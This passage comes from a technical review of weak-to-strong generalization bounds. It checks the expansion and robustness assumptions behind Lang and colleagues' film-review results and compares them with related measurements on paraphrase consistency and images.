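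However, Theorems B.1 and B.2 use only the examples at which the student is also robust, and the proposition does not cover those sets. Whether a student is robust at a review depends on its labels for all the neighbours, most of which are not in the sample. A simple class of students can therefore produce complicated sets. For example, the class in which each student labels exactly one text positive and the rest negative has VC dimension 1. Within the negative class, the robust non-mistakes of such a student are all the reviews except that one text and its neighbours. Since neighbourhoods can have any shape, these sets can have any VC dimension.

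The gap is probably not serious in practice. If the neighbourhoods are balls of radius r in a representation, and the student is a linear classifier on it, the experimenter can count an example as robust only if it lies more than r from the decision boundary. The examples that are both robust and right then lie on one side of a shifted boundary, and the proposition's limit still applies. If the neighbours are paraphrases and each text has at most k of them, the student's robust set on m texts is determined by its labels on at most m(k + 1) texts. This multiplies the quantity inside the logarithm by about k. In the example below, a million paraphrases per review would increase the margin less than threefold.

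### How much data the guarantee needs

The film-review test of Lang and colleagues uses linear classifiers on 768-dimensional SentenceBERT vectors. Including the intercept, these classifiers have a VC dimension of 769. Covered negative reviews make up about 4% of the 25,000 test reviews, and the teacher labels 89.5% of them correctly, so there are roughly 895 good examples and 105 bad ones.

Let q̄ be 0.5, which excludes students that are wrong on more than half of the good reviews, and let δ be 0.05. If we ignore the complication about robust sets, the formula as printed gives a margin of about 184, and restoring the missing factor reduces it to about 89. Both margins are too large to be useful, because the ratio cannot exceed 2 when its numerator is at most 1 and its denominator is at least 0.5. Reducing the margin to 0.1 with the same proportions of good and bad reviews would require about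 3.5 billion bad reviews under the printed formula, or about 750 million under the corrected one.

For a single set chosen before looking at the sample, the paper's corresponding inequality gives a margin of 0.78 with the same 1,000 reviews. Most of the margin of 89 therefore comes from covering all linear classifiers at once.

The sample is too small for the class, so a tighter proof would not help. In 768 dimensions, a linear classifier can assign any labels to 769 points, unless they all lie on one hyperplane. So for any 664 of the good reviews, there is a linear classifier that is right on those reviews and wrong on all 105 rewrites. Its set contains at least 74% of the good reviews and none of the rewrites, so its ratio is 0. An exact search over all linear classifiers would therefore return c = 0 on this sample, however well the population expands. No ordinary training procedure would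 produce that classifier, and it would probably be robust almost nowhere. To learn anything from 1,000 reviews, the experimenter has to consider a much smaller class of students.

### Finding the worst set

A larger sample would make the exact minimum more informative but harder to compute. If every subset of the good reviews counts, 895 reviews have about 10^269 subsets. Checking that they all expand enough is coNP-complete, a result Lang and colleagues take from *The complexity of testing whether a graph is a superconcentrator* (Papadimitriou, Yannakakis and colleagues, 1981). This means that a single badly expanding set is quick to verify and shows that expansion fails, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that no such set exists.

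The search may still be hard when the sets are restricted to those that a student class can produce. For linear students, it resembles finding the plane that separates two overlapping groups of points with the fewest errors, which is NP-hard when the number of dimensions can grow.

Lang and colleagues use a heuristic instead. If the training algorithm is deterministic once its data are fixed, the only students that matter are those that it returns for some training sample. The experimenter can therefore sample students by retraining:

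1. Draw a random 80% of the covered training reviews and train a linear classifier on their weak labels.
2. Use the other 20% to decide when to stop training, again with weak labels.
3. Compute the classifier's ratio on separate test reviews and their rewrites.
4. Repeat with new subsets and keep the smallest ratio.

Lang and colleagues trained five classifiers in this way. The five were probably similar, because any two random 80% subsets of the same pool share, on average, 80% of their members. If the subsets are drawn independently, a sixth classifier would have a one-in-six chance of a lower ratio than any of the first five. At 95% confidence, five runs leave open the possibility that as many as 45% of retrained classifiers would have lower ratios than the minimum found. With 59 runs, that figure falls to 5%. Retraining a linear classifier on stored vectors takes little compute, so there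 is little reason to stop at five runs.

More runs also do little statistical harm. The classifiers are trained without the test reviews, so the experimenter can treat them as a fixed list, and the sampling margin grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. With 105 bad reviews, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a 95% margin on the numerator of 0.12 for one classifier, 0.15 for five and 0.22 for a thousand. These margins cover only the classifiers on the list, but they are small enough to be useful.

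Retraining on subsets varies only the training data. An experimenter could also vary the regularisation, the size of the subsets or the starting weights, as long as an engineer might plausibly have used the resulting classifiers. The class can exclude students that fit the weak labels too badly to meet the second condition of Theorem B.1, because the bound does not apply to them.

### Errors in both directions

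The oracle lowers the ratio of each set, but an incomplete search raises the measured minimum. If the true constant is 0.6, the oracle might lower every ratio by a tenth while the search misses the worst students and returns 0.7. That estimate would be too high even though the oracle was conservative for every set checked.

Sampling error can make the estimate for a single classifier too high or too low. Taking the smallest of several noisy estimates tends to select ones that are too low, which makes the result slightly more conservative. Rewrites that change the true label can raise the result. Since nobody knows the relative sizes of these effects, a measured constant is evidence for expansion but not a lower bound on the true constant.

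The experimenter can reduce the oracle's error by generating several rewrites of each bad review and counting the review as reached if at least one rewrite lies in U. This can only raise the estimate for each set, which remains conservative. The error from an incomplete search is harder to reduce, because the retraining procedure is not designed to find sets that expand poorly.

### Training an adversary

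A stronger search would train a classifier, or critic, specifically to have a low ratio. It should be right on the good reviews and wrong on the rewrites. To test whether any critic has a ratio below some value λ, the experimenter can minimise the critic's accuracy on the rewrites minus λ times its accuracy on the good reviews. If the result is negative, the critic's ratio is below λ, and the experimenter lowers λ and tries again. The experimenter must test the critic on reviews and rewrites that were not in its training set, because it can reach a ratio of 0 on the training set by memorising it, as the 768-dimensional example shows.

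In this search, all the good reviews and all the rewrites belong to the same true class, so a critic that is right on the good reviews and wrong on the rewrites is a detector of machine-written text. If it recognises human and machine-written text 90% of the time each, its accuracies are 0.9 on the reviews and 0.1 on the rewrites, and its ratio is 0.11. Language models tend to leave stylistic traces, and a linear classifier on a good representation can probably find some of them. An unrestricted adversarial search might therefore reveal much more about the oracle's prose than about sentiment.

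The robustness requirement rules out most of these detectors. A critic that labels a real review "negative" and its rewrite "positive" is not robust at either one, so the rewrite does not count in the numerator, and many of the good reviews with machine-written paraphrases drop out of the denominator. A useful adversary would therefore need a third objective, to give each review the same label as its paraphrases. To succeed, it would have to be wrong on the bad reviews and their rewrites but right on the good reviews and their paraphrases. It would then be a student that has copied the teacher's mistakes in a stable way, which the expansion assumption is meant to rule out. If a serious search failed to find such a student, that would be much stronger evidence for expansion than five ordinary retrains can provide.

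### Distances between distributions

The rewrites and the real good reviews are two distributions over the same kind of text, so estimating c is related to the older statistical problem of measuring how far apart two distributions are. For a family of sets, this distance can be defined as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set. If the distance is d for the sets a student class produces, every set containing at least a share q of the good reviews has a ratio of at least 1 − d/q. For example, if q = 0.5 and d = 0.1, c is at least 0.8.

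In *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004) developed a way to detect and estimate changes between distributions from samples, with statistical guarantees. They assumed independent data points but nothing about the shape of either distribution. Lang and colleagues credit them with showing that a finite sample is enough to estimate the distance between two domains over the mistake sets of a hypothesis class. Theorem D.1 gives a similar result for a ratio, which is harder to estimate because errors in a small denominator can dominate the result.

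A small distance guarantees expansion, but expansion can also hold when the distance is large. For example, the rewrites can be concentrated in one part of the good group, which makes the distance large, while each student in the class still has similar accuracy on the rewrites and on the good group. The distance also counts differences in both directions, but only sets that contain too few rewrites can make expansion fail.

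### Disagreement discrepancy

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) uses trained critics for a related purpose, to bound a finished classifier's error on a new distribution (the target). Labels are available for data from the original distribution (the source) but not from the target. The critic learns to agree with the classifier on the source and disagree with it on the target. Its disagreement discrepancy is the rate of disagreement on the target minus the rate on the source.

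The classifier's true error on the target equals its error on the source plus its discrepancy with the true labelling. Nobody knows the true labelling on the target, but if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large, it can take the true labelling's place in an upper bound. The full bound adds a margin for sampling error:

target error ≤ source error + critic's discrepancy + √( (n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ),

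where n_S and n_T are the sizes of the source and target samples.

For the expansion test, the good reviews replace the source, the rewrites replace the target, and the true label replaces the classifier's prediction. A critic that is right on a share v of the good reviews and a share p of the rewrites has a discrepancy of v − p and a ratio of p/v = 1 − (v − p)/v. When v is close to 1, maximising the discrepancy is almost the same as minimising the ratio. For example, a critic with v = 0.95 and a discrepancy of 0.3 has a ratio of 0.68.

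An incomplete search matters less for Rosenfeld and Garg's method than for estimating expansion. Finding the best critic is also intractable, but their method only needs a critic that does at least as well as the true labelling, which is fixed and was not chosen adversarially. An imperfect critic may well meet that requirement. The expansion of a whole student class depends on the lowest ratio in the class, which could belong to any student the search missed.

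Rosenfeld and Garg also checked their assumption by comparing their bounds with true errors on 11 image benchmarks. With linear critics on a network's full features, the bound held in every case but differed from the true error by 0.28 on average. With critics restricted to the network's output scores, it held in 98.9% of cases and the average difference fell to 0.15. These figures exclude networks trained to make the source and target hard to tell apart, for which the output-score bound held only 75% of the time. Restricting the critics further, to a few principal components of the features, eventually made the bounds invalid. The choice of class matters in a similar way for expansion tests, because a class that is too rich gives a constant near 0 and one that is too narrow gives a constant that is too high. Checking expansion tests against true errors would require measured constants and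 true student errors for many pairs of teacher and dataset, and Lang and colleagues measured only one such pair.

A search may also fail because of its loss function. Accuracy changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and training has to minimise a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the substitute used by Rosenfeld and Garg can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic's form. Searches using their replacement found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested, so the earlier searches had often missed the largest discrepancy.

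The flaw is less worrying for film reviews. With two labels and equal weights on the two parts of the objective, the loss becomes ordinary logistic regression, which finds the right critic if the data are unlimited and the critic can take any form. This guarantee does not cover linear critics, and Marchant and colleagues leave guarantees for restricted classes of critics to future work. An experimenter should therefore try several losses and starting points and keep the lowest ratio on held-out pairs.

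Another successor, *ODD* (2025), makes the critic less aggressive. It reports that, on synthetic two-dimensional data, Rosenfeld and Garg's critics still disagree with the classifier on much of the target even when the target overlaps heavily with the source. This makes their error bounds too pessimistic. The new method encourages agreement in the overlap and gets tighter bounds. Good rewrites should overlap heavily with real reviews, so the same change would tend to raise a measured expansion constant. But it would do so by skipping some of the classifiers with the lowest ratios, which is justified only if there is a separate reason to think training would never produce them.

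## Adding robustness and sampling error to the bounds

Lang and colleagues estimated the expansion constants for the film reviews and put them into Theorems B.1 and B.2 to calculate error bounds for the student. To focus on expansion, they ignored the non-robust shares ρ(S_i) and ρ(T_i). This amounts to treating the student as robust everywhere, which can produce a negative error bound, as the word-counting student showed.

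### Average disagreement

Few ordinary classifiers are strictly robust (η = 0). A student is non-robust at a review if it labels even one paraphrase differently, and every review has a huge number of paraphrases. Lang and colleagues point out that weak-to-strong generalization also happens without adversarial training, so they prove versions of their bounds for students that are robust only on average.

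These versions use γ, the probability that the student gives different labels to a random example from a group and a random neighbour of that example. (This γ is unrelated to the sample-size ratio in Theorem D.1.) An experimenter can estimate this probability by paraphrasing each review in a sample once and counting the label changes. With 1,000 reviews and a true rate of 5%, the estimate will usually be within 1.4 percentage points. However, the theory draws neighbours in proportion to their probability as real reviews, while a paraphrase model produces some phrasings more often than real reviewers do.

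Since γ is the average of r(f, x) over the group, Markov's inequality limits the share of examples on which the student is not η-robust to at most γ/η. If γ is 0.03, at most 30% of the group is non-robust at η = 0.1, and at most 10% at η = 0.3. At η = 0, the inequality gives no upper limit, but the share that is non-robust in this strict sense is at least γ.

Markov's inequality is often pessimistic. Suppose one student changes its label on every neighbour of 3% of the reviews, and another changes its label on 3% of the neighbours of every review. Both have γ = 0.03, but at η = 0.1 the non-robust share is 3% for the first student and 0 for the second. To measure this share, the experimenter has to sample several paraphrases of each review and estimate r(f, x) for each review. Sampling still can't establish strict robustness, because the student's label might change on a paraphrase outside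 the sample.

### Robust expansion

If a student may disagree with a few neighbours of each good review, those few could be exactly the bad ones that the proof relies on. Lang and colleagues therefore replace ordinary expansion with robust expansion, which must still hold when some links are removed.

They give each link between neighbours a weight equal to the product of the two examples' probabilities. For a set U, the η-robust neighbourhood size in a group A is

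P_{1−η}(U, A) = the smallest P(V | A) over all sets V that keep at least 1 − η of U's total link weight.

Robust expansion then requires P_{1−η}(U, A) > c · P(U | B) for every set U in the family that makes up more than a fraction q of B. When η = 0, this is ordinary expansion.

The condition is demanding because the total link weight includes links that lead outside A. In the twelve-review example, six links connect the good reviews to three of the four bad ones. Suppose each of the eight good reviews also has ten uncovered neighbours, all equally likely. The links to bad reviews are then 6 of 86, or 7%. A student can disagree with every bad neighbour and still be 0.1-robust at every good review, so robust expansion at η = 0.1 is 0.

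Something similar could happen with the real reviews. Only about 0.8% of negative test reviews are covered and wrongly labelled. If a good review's neighbours were spread evenly over the negative class, η would have to be below 0.8% for any robust expansion to remain. To keep γ/η below 26%, a threshold that matters later, γ would then have to be below about 0.2%.

Robust expansion is also harder to estimate. For each set U, the experimenter must find the bad reviews that are easiest to cut off, which are those with the least probable neighbours in U. This requires knowing the probabilities of the real reviews around each bad review, but a finite sample contains almost none of those neighbours. An oracle can't supply these probabilities because it only shows that a link exists, and the link may have almost no weight. The inequality that made ordinary expansion measurable therefore no longer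 helps.

Lang and colleagues measured only ordinary expansion. A set's robust neighbourhood is never larger than its ordinary neighbourhood, so combining their constants with a non-robust share of γ/η could give a bound that is too low.

### Comparing labels on the generated pairs

A narrower definition of neighbours avoids some of these problems. For Theorem B.1, the experimenter can treat two reviews as neighbours only if one is bad and the other is a good review that the oracle could produce from it. All the link weight of a good review then goes to bad reviews, and robustness means giving both reviews in a pair the same label. Testing this takes little work because the experimenter already has the pairs.

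Let a be the share of rewrites that the student gets right, and d the share of pairs in which it is right on the rewrite but wrong on the original. The student is then right on at least a − d of the bad reviews. With two labels, the accounting identity behind Theorem B.1 gives

err(f, y | S_i) ≤ w_i + α_i − 2α_i(a − d).

If d is 0 and every figure comes from the same student, the right-hand side equals the bound from Theorem B.1 without its robustness term. The bounds that Lang and colleagues published for covered reviews, 0.05 for the negative class and 0.37 for the positive class, are therefore estimates of what the student's error would be if the student did as well on the teacher's mistakes as on their rewrites.

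For the most part, it apparently did. The published figures imply that the student was right on roughly 82% of the negative rewrites and 86% of the original bad negative reviews, compared with roughly 37% and 41% for positive reviews. These calculations combine rounded figures that may come from different training runs, but they explain why the published values are so close to the student's reported errors (0.05 against 0.04, and 0.37 against 0.35).

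Similar accuracies don't show that the student is robust. With accuracies of 82% and 86%, its labels could differ on 4% to 32% of the negative pairs. If they differ on few, the student's corrections follow the links, as the theory predicts, but if they differ on many, the student is correcting the teacher for some other reason and the match between bound and error is partly luck. For the word-counting student, d would be 100%.

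### Putting the robustness term back

The following table gives the bounds for all four groups of film reviews with the missing term restored, calculated from the expansion constants that Lang and colleagues published. In each row, ρ is the non-robust share of the group. For covered reviews, the bound is informative if it is below the teacher's error rate; for uncovered reviews, it is informative if it is below 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. The last column shows how much the bound rises when the weak error rises by 0.01.

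| Reviews | Published bound | Bound with robustness | Error to beat | Informative while | Rise per 0.01 of weak error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered negative | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.23ρ | 0.11 | ρ is below 26% | 0.01 |
| Covered positive | 0.37 | 0.37 + 0.65ρ | 0.33 | never | 0.02 |
| Uncovered negative | 0.37 | 0.35 + 4.1ρ | 0.50 | ρ is below 2% | 0.29 |
| Uncovered positive | 0.33 | 0.34 + 1.6ρ | 0.50 | ρ is below 10% | 0.03 |

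The result for covered negative reviews is fairly sturdy. The student could be non-robust at a quarter of them and the bound would still be below the teacher's error rate. (With a teacher error rate of 10.5%, which Lang and colleagues report elsewhere, the limit is 23% instead of 26%.)

This calculation keeps c at its published value of 0.848, but c can change too. In the theorem, c counts only reviews at which the student is robust, and the description of the experiment mentions no such restriction. Suppose that, among the reviews it gets right, the student is robust at 90% of the real good reviews but only 70% of the rewrites. Then c falls to 0.66. If the non-robust share of S_0 is 10%, the bound is 0.11, no better than the teacher, whereas the formula in the table gives 0.07. The bound therefore depends on where the student is non-robust, as well as how often.

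The bound for uncovered negative reviews is much weaker. Theorem B.2 applies only if w_i + ρ(T_i) is below c₁(1 − q − α_i), which is at most 0.142 with c₁ = 0.16 and α_0 = 0.11. Because the weak error is already 0.12, the theorem no longer applies if the student is non-robust at more than about 2% of these reviews. If q is above 0.14, it doesn't apply even to a perfectly robust student.

The robustness coefficient printed in Theorem B.2 also fails here, because it requires c_min/c_max to be above 2α_i. The constants for uncovered negative reviews are 0.16 and 0.98, so their ratio is 0.16, while 2α_0 is 0.22. The coefficient comes to −0.94, and the bound would improve as the student became less robust. The mistake enters in the last simplification of the proof. The line before it gives the coefficient

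1 + c₂α_i / (c₁ − (c₁ + c₂)α_i),

which is about 4.1. For uncovered positive reviews the printed coefficient is valid but unnecessarily large, at 5.5 compared with 1.6 from the earlier line.

Rounding the weak error can determine whether the bound for uncovered negative reviews is informative. Increasing the weak error from 0.12 to 0.125, or about five reviews in 1,000, raises the bound from 0.35 to 0.50, while decreasing it to 0.115 lowers the bound to 0.21. The looser theorem, which requires expansion only into good examples, is less sensitive but gives bounds of 0.84 for negative reviews and 0.58 for positive ones, even with full robustness.

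### Sampling error in the constants

The constants come from small samples. Lang and colleagues give no counts, but if they used the whole test set, they had about 165 bad positive reviews and about 105 bad negative ones.

For a single student chosen in advance, the usual normal approximation gives 95% intervals for c of roughly 0.85 ± 0.08 in the negative class and 0.50 ± 0.10 in the positive class. These intervals account only for sampling error, not for invalid rewrites or an incomplete search.

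With full robustness, the bound for covered negative reviews equals the teacher's error rate when c is 0.58, and the measured c is well above that. It would still be about 0.69 under the more cautious margin of 0.15 that Hoeffding's inequality gives for the accuracy of five classifiers on the rewrites. When c is 0.77, the lower end of the narrower interval, the bound is 0.07 and remains informative up to a non-robust share of 20%.

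The positive class breaks even at c = 0.56, which is inside its interval of 0.40 to 0.60. Over that interval, the bound falls from about 0.43 to 0.30, a range that includes the teacher's error rate of 0.33, so the data don't clearly separate this class from break-even. The student's results are also ambiguous. Its average accuracy on covered positive reviews was slightly higher than the teacher's (69.1% against 67.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points), but its worst run was less accurate than the teacher.

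Sampling error could also invalidate the bound for uncovered negative reviews. The theorem fails if c₁ is below 0.135, even for a fully robust student. The constant c₁ depends on the student's mistakes on rewrites of about 895 good reviews, and the student probably made only about 20. Three or four fewer mistakes would have put c₁ below 0.135.

### How consistent models are under paraphrase

There appears to be no published measurement of γ for a student trained on weak labels. The property does appear in theoretical work such as *DC-W2S* (2026), a paper on weak-to-strong training for models that grade steps of biological reasoning. The paper defines a class of η-robust students and proves a generalization bound for it.

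The closest available figures come from *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026), which tested sentiment classifiers on 5,000 Yelp reviews and language-model paraphrases of them. Depending on the classifier and the paraphraser, 11.5% to 17.7% of the predicted labels changed. In one combination, 291 of the 573 changes corrected errors and 282 introduced new ones, so accuracy hardly moved. Some labels may have changed because the paraphrase altered the sentiment, in which case these rates overstate γ.

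If the film-review student were equally inconsistent, its strict non-robust share would be at least 11.5%, and the strict form of Theorem B.2 would not apply to uncovered negative reviews. At non-robust shares of 11.5% to 17.7%, with c unchanged, the bound for covered negative reviews would be 0.08 to 0.09, still below the teacher's error rate.

But strict robustness depends on all the paraphrases of a review, and testing more of them reveals more disagreement. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, GPT-3.5's accuracy on TruthfulQA changed by only 0.5 percentage points between the original questions and a majority vote over the paraphrases, but the vote differed from the original answer on 16% of the questions. At least two versions received different labels on 31% of the questions. If the film-review student's non-robust share were similarly close to twice the rate for a single paraphrase,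 the bound for covered negative reviews would be 0.10 to 0.13, which spans the teacher's 0.11. Question answering is a different task, so this only roughly indicates that the strict version of the theorem could lose its one clear success.

An average rate can also hide which inputs a model labels inconsistently. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measured how often guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, change their labels when the text is paraphrased. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA Guard v3 changed its label on 0.25% of the inputs it had confidently rated safe, 50% of those it had confidently rated unsafe, and 83% of those in between. If most inputs are clearly safe, the average rate of label changes will be low. The teacher's labels may be similarly unstable on the film reviews it gets wrong, since each of those reviews contains a word that usually signals the opposite sentiment.

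Paraphrasing also affects sentence embeddings, which the film-review student uses. *PTEB* (2025) tested embedding models on paraphrased versions of standard tasks and found that average performance dropped most on classification. *PTEB* suggests that classifiers may rely on keywords that paraphrasing removes. The film-review student could easily do the same, because its training labels came from the words "incredible" and "horrible".

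A low γ does not by itself show that a student is accurate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found that several models gave very consistent answers across paraphrases, but often with low accuracy. A student that calls every review negative has γ = 0 but misclassifies every positive review. The theorems exclude this case through the weak error, so the experimenter should report both γ and the weak error for the same student.

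### Fragility and explanation

The sensitivity of the bound for uncovered negative reviews resembles a problem in other theories of generalization. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures used to explain why neural networks generalize are fragile, because small changes in training can alter them drastically while barely affecting the network's performance. Their main example is the path norm, a measure of the size of a network's weights. For an image classifier trained with a learning rate of 0.01, switching the optimizer from SGD with momentum to Adam reduced the path norm from about 10⁵ to about 10⁻¹. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised it back to between 10⁵ and 10⁶, and the test error changed little throughout.

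The expansion bounds avoid one cause of this because the weak error, the expansion constant and the non-robust share depend on the labels the student gives. Rescaling the student's weights without changing any label leaves all three the same. But measures that depend only on labels can also be fragile. When five more disagreements in 1,000 reviews move a bound from 0.35 to 0.50, we learn little about the student from the bound. The same five disagreements move the bound for covered negative reviews by only 0.006.

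Zhang and Louis recommend testing a proposed measure by varying the optimizer and learning rate, tracking the measure during training, and checking that it ranks datasets by difficulty. The film-review experiment used one learning rate and one weight decay, so it doesn't cover the first test. Comparing the two classes gives a small version of the ranking test. For covered reviews, the bounds correctly rank the positive class as harder. For uncovered reviews, they rank the negative class as harder (0.37 against 0.33), but the student's worst error was higher on positive reviews (0.29 against 0.16).

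One reply is that a bound can explain something without being tight. Lang and colleagues want their bounds to correlate with actual correction, which a loose bound could do. Zhang and Louis would agree that tightness is the wrong standard. They examine a very tight bound based on compressing networks and find that it is tight mainly because it includes the compressed network's large training error. The term meant to measure complexity hardly changes as the training set grows.

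This defence works reasonably well for covered reviews. The bound identifies a mechanism, changes smoothly with its inputs and ranks the two classes correctly, although two classes are very little evidence of a correlation. The defence works badly for uncovered negative reviews, where the theorem barely applies and the ranking is wrong. It also doesn't justify omitting the robustness term, because the explanation depends on the student carrying correct labels between neighbours, and nobody has checked whether this student does.

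## What has been measured on images

No one appears to have directly measured the expansion constants in Theorems B.1 and B.2 on images, and the film-review experiment is still the only direct measurement of them. Researchers do train strong vision models on the labels of weak ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the teacher is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student is DINO ViT-B/8, a much newer network pretrained without labels. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) studies the effect in CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. Such work is mainly about the student's accuracy. The nearest evidence about neighbouring images comes from self-training and from contrastive learning, a pretraining method that uses no teacher.

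### Searching for mistakes in generated images

Wei and colleagues tested expansion on images from BigGAN, a network that turns a random vector (the latent) and a class into a picture. This let them search among all the images BigGAN can produce, not only those in a dataset.

1. They grouped ImageNet classes into ten broad ones, such as dog, boat and fungus, and generated 1,000 images of each.
2. They trained a classifier on these images. It was right on 93.74% of validation images, so its mistakes make up about 6.26% of the population.
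3. They generated another 200 images per class. Starting from each image's own latent, they adjusted the latent over 2,000 steps to find a similar picture that the classifier got wrong.
4. They counted the images for which this search found a mistake within a distance of 19.765.

The count came to 20%, so the neighbourhood of the mistakes is about 3.2 times as large as the set of mistakes. Wei and colleagues' theorem for self-training requires a factor above 3, so the data narrowly meet this condition. The search may have missed some neighbours, in which case the true factor is higher.

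This is weaker support than it sounds. The theorem requires every set of that size or smaller within each class to expand, but the experiment tested only one set, spanning all ten classes. With 2,000 images, sampling error alone gives the estimate a range of 2.9 to 3.5. If 3.2 were the true constant, the theorem would limit the new classifier's error to 5.7% plus 2.9 times the share of images that lie very close to another class. That limit improves on 6.26% only if the share is below 0.2%.

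The radius is also an unusual number, so Wei and colleagues probably chose it to include 20% of the images. If so, the finding is how small the radius is, rather than the 20%. They describe it as an average change of 0.024 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.024 is the squared radius divided by the number of pixels. The root-mean-square change in a colour value is about 0.09. They did report that the neighbours looked very similar to the originals.

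The result partly translates into the terms of Lang and colleagues. The 20% includes the images that the classifier already got wrong, since every image is its own neighbour. Without them, about 15% of the good images have a bad neighbour. The adapted self-training bound requires more than 6.7% here, so the full set of mistakes easily meets that condition. Theorem B.1 requires expansion in the other direction, from good images to bad ones. The search provides little evidence about that, because the mistakes it found are not a random sample of the classifier's mistakes.

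Wei and colleagues then used the classifier as a teacher, training a new classifier on its labels for 10,000 more images per class and penalizing the new one for changing its answer under small perturbations. Accuracy rose to 95.69%. The new classifier also corrected 67% of the mistakes that the search had found, excluding those almost identical to their starting images. It corrected more of the mistakes that were close to their starting images.

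We would expect this if correct labels spread between neighbours. But the search was for pictures that fool the first classifier in particular, so a second classifier might get many of them right however it was trained, especially those that had changed least. Testing the same pictures on a classifier trained without the penalty would have helped to separate the two explanations.

### Expansion built into the generator

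The same experiment illustrates how a population can expand even when a sample from it does not. Wei and colleagues also searched 100,000 generated training images for the nearest neighbours of misclassified images. The nearest neighbours in this sample were much further away than those found by searching the generator.

Wei and colleagues argue that a student can benefit from neighbours outside its training sample because neural networks extrapolate. If a network labels the surroundings of its training images consistently and by a wide enough margin, generalization theory implies that it also does so around most unseen images. Its labels then agree along chains of neighbours that include images it never saw. A nearest-neighbour method, by contrast, needs those intermediate images in its sample, and the number required grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

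Generated images may expand better than photographs. Wei and colleagues prove that their Gaussian example expands by the same factor after its points pass through a generator that stretches or shrinks distances by at most a factor κ, as long as the neighbourhoods become κ times as wide. BigGAN is roughly this kind of generator, so a test on its images partly confirms a property of BigGAN rather than of photographs. The photographs it can't imitate may be the ones with the fewest neighbours.

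### Connectivity between classes and domains

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to augmented versions of the same image and different representations to different images. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) studied why a network pretrained this way on unlabelled images from different domains, such as sketches and photographs, can classify photographs after training on labels for the sketches alone. The sketches resemble the covered examples in Theorem B.2, with perfect labels, and the photographs resemble the uncovered examples.

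The explanation depends on connectivity, which is how often augmentation produces similar pictures from two groups of images. For example, a crop of a clock sketch may look much like a crop of a clock photograph. The theory requires clock sketches to be better connected to both clock photographs and butterfly sketches than to butterfly photographs.

Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish augmented images of two groups and used its error rate as a proxy for connectivity. An error of 50% means the groups are indistinguishable, and an error near 0 means they hardly overlap. They used Living-17, a benchmark made from ImageNet, and DomainNet, which has 40 classes in four domains. The table gives the average error rates.

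| Dataset and classifier | Same class, different domain | Different class, same domain | Different class and domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, trained from scratch | 36.6% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| DomainNet, trained from scratch | 27.4% | 32.9% | 25.1% |
| DomainNet, starting from CLIP | 4.6% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

The required order holds in every row, but the measured overlap depends heavily on the classifier. On DomainNet, starting from CLIP rather than training from scratch reduces the errors by factors of 6 to 47. Shen and colleagues note that the classifiers trained from scratch had few training images and may therefore overestimate connectivity. Apart from sampling error, a trained classifier can only overestimate overlap, because a better classifier might make fewer mistakes, whereas a neighbourhood oracle underestimates it.

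Shen and colleagues then used these estimates to predict accuracy for the 12 pairs of source and target domains in DomainNet. They divided the first two kinds of connectivity by the third and fitted

target accuracy ≈ (cross-domain ratio)^14.9 × (cross-class ratio)^2.7,

with accuracy measured relative to the worst source for the same target. The fit explained 78% of the variance (R² = 0.78) for SwAV, their main contrastive method. For two other contrastive methods the figures were 0.79 and 0.60, but for methods without contrastive pretraining the average was only 0.21. This suggests that the ratios do more than identify easy pairs of domains.

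Still, the formula has two fitted exponents and only 12 data points, four of which serve as baselines. The first exponent is so large that a 1% error in the cross-domain ratio changes the predicted accuracy by about 16%, and the estimates in the table differ by far more than 1%.

An experiment on Living-17 gives better evidence because Shen and colleagues changed connectivity themselves. They trained a classifier to recognise an image's domain, then pretrained a network only on the images that the classifier was most confident about, which should connect the domains least. At all five subset sizes, this network was less accurate on the target domain than networks pretrained on random subsets of the same size, by 4% to 16%. The selected images may also have been less varied, which could have contributed to the drop.

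These experiments don't measure the constants in Theorem B.2. Connectivity is an average over two whole groups, so it can be high even if one kind of photograph isn't connected to any sketch. The constant c₁ is a minimum, and a student that made its mistakes on those photographs would lower it. The source domain also has no wrong labels, so the experiments provide no evidence about c₂.

### Do augmented images overlap at all?

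In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022), Saunshi, Ash and colleagues argued that augmented versions of different images hardly overlap in practice. For each class of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, they trained a network to identify which of 5,000 images an augmented image came from. On new augmentations of the same images, the network was right more than 99.5% of the time.

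If overlap is this rare, theories that rely on it give useless bounds. One such bound is the share of augmented pictures whose class is unrecoverable, divided by a measure of how well connected the images are. Saunshi and colleagues prove that this measure is at most about twice the error rate in the identification task, so an error rate of 0.5% limits it to about 0.01. Even if the class were unrecoverable for only 1% of augmented pictures, the bound would be around 1 or higher, up to a constant factor. Expansion has a similar problem when neighbours are defined as images with overlapping augmentations. If no two images overlap, no bad image has a good neighbour, and c is 0.

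However, the identification test has the same weakness as looking for neighbours in a training set. A network can tell 5,000 sampled images apart even if the population contains a continuous series of images between them. In the Gaussian example from Wei and colleagues, the sampled points are so far apart that the same test would give almost perfect accuracy, although the population expands well. Saunshi and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorems by treating the given images as the whole population. Their measurement therefore shows that samples of CIFAR-10 images hardly overlap, but it doesn't establish whether the population does.

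Another of their experiments added a few pseudorandom pixels to each image so that the augmented versions of different images could not overlap. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer then learned representations that were almost useless for classification, even though their contrastive loss was lower than that of ResNet-18, an older convolutional network. ResNet-18 ignored the added pixels and classified about as well as before. Overlap is therefore not always necessary for learning useful representations, and how much its absence matters depends on the network.

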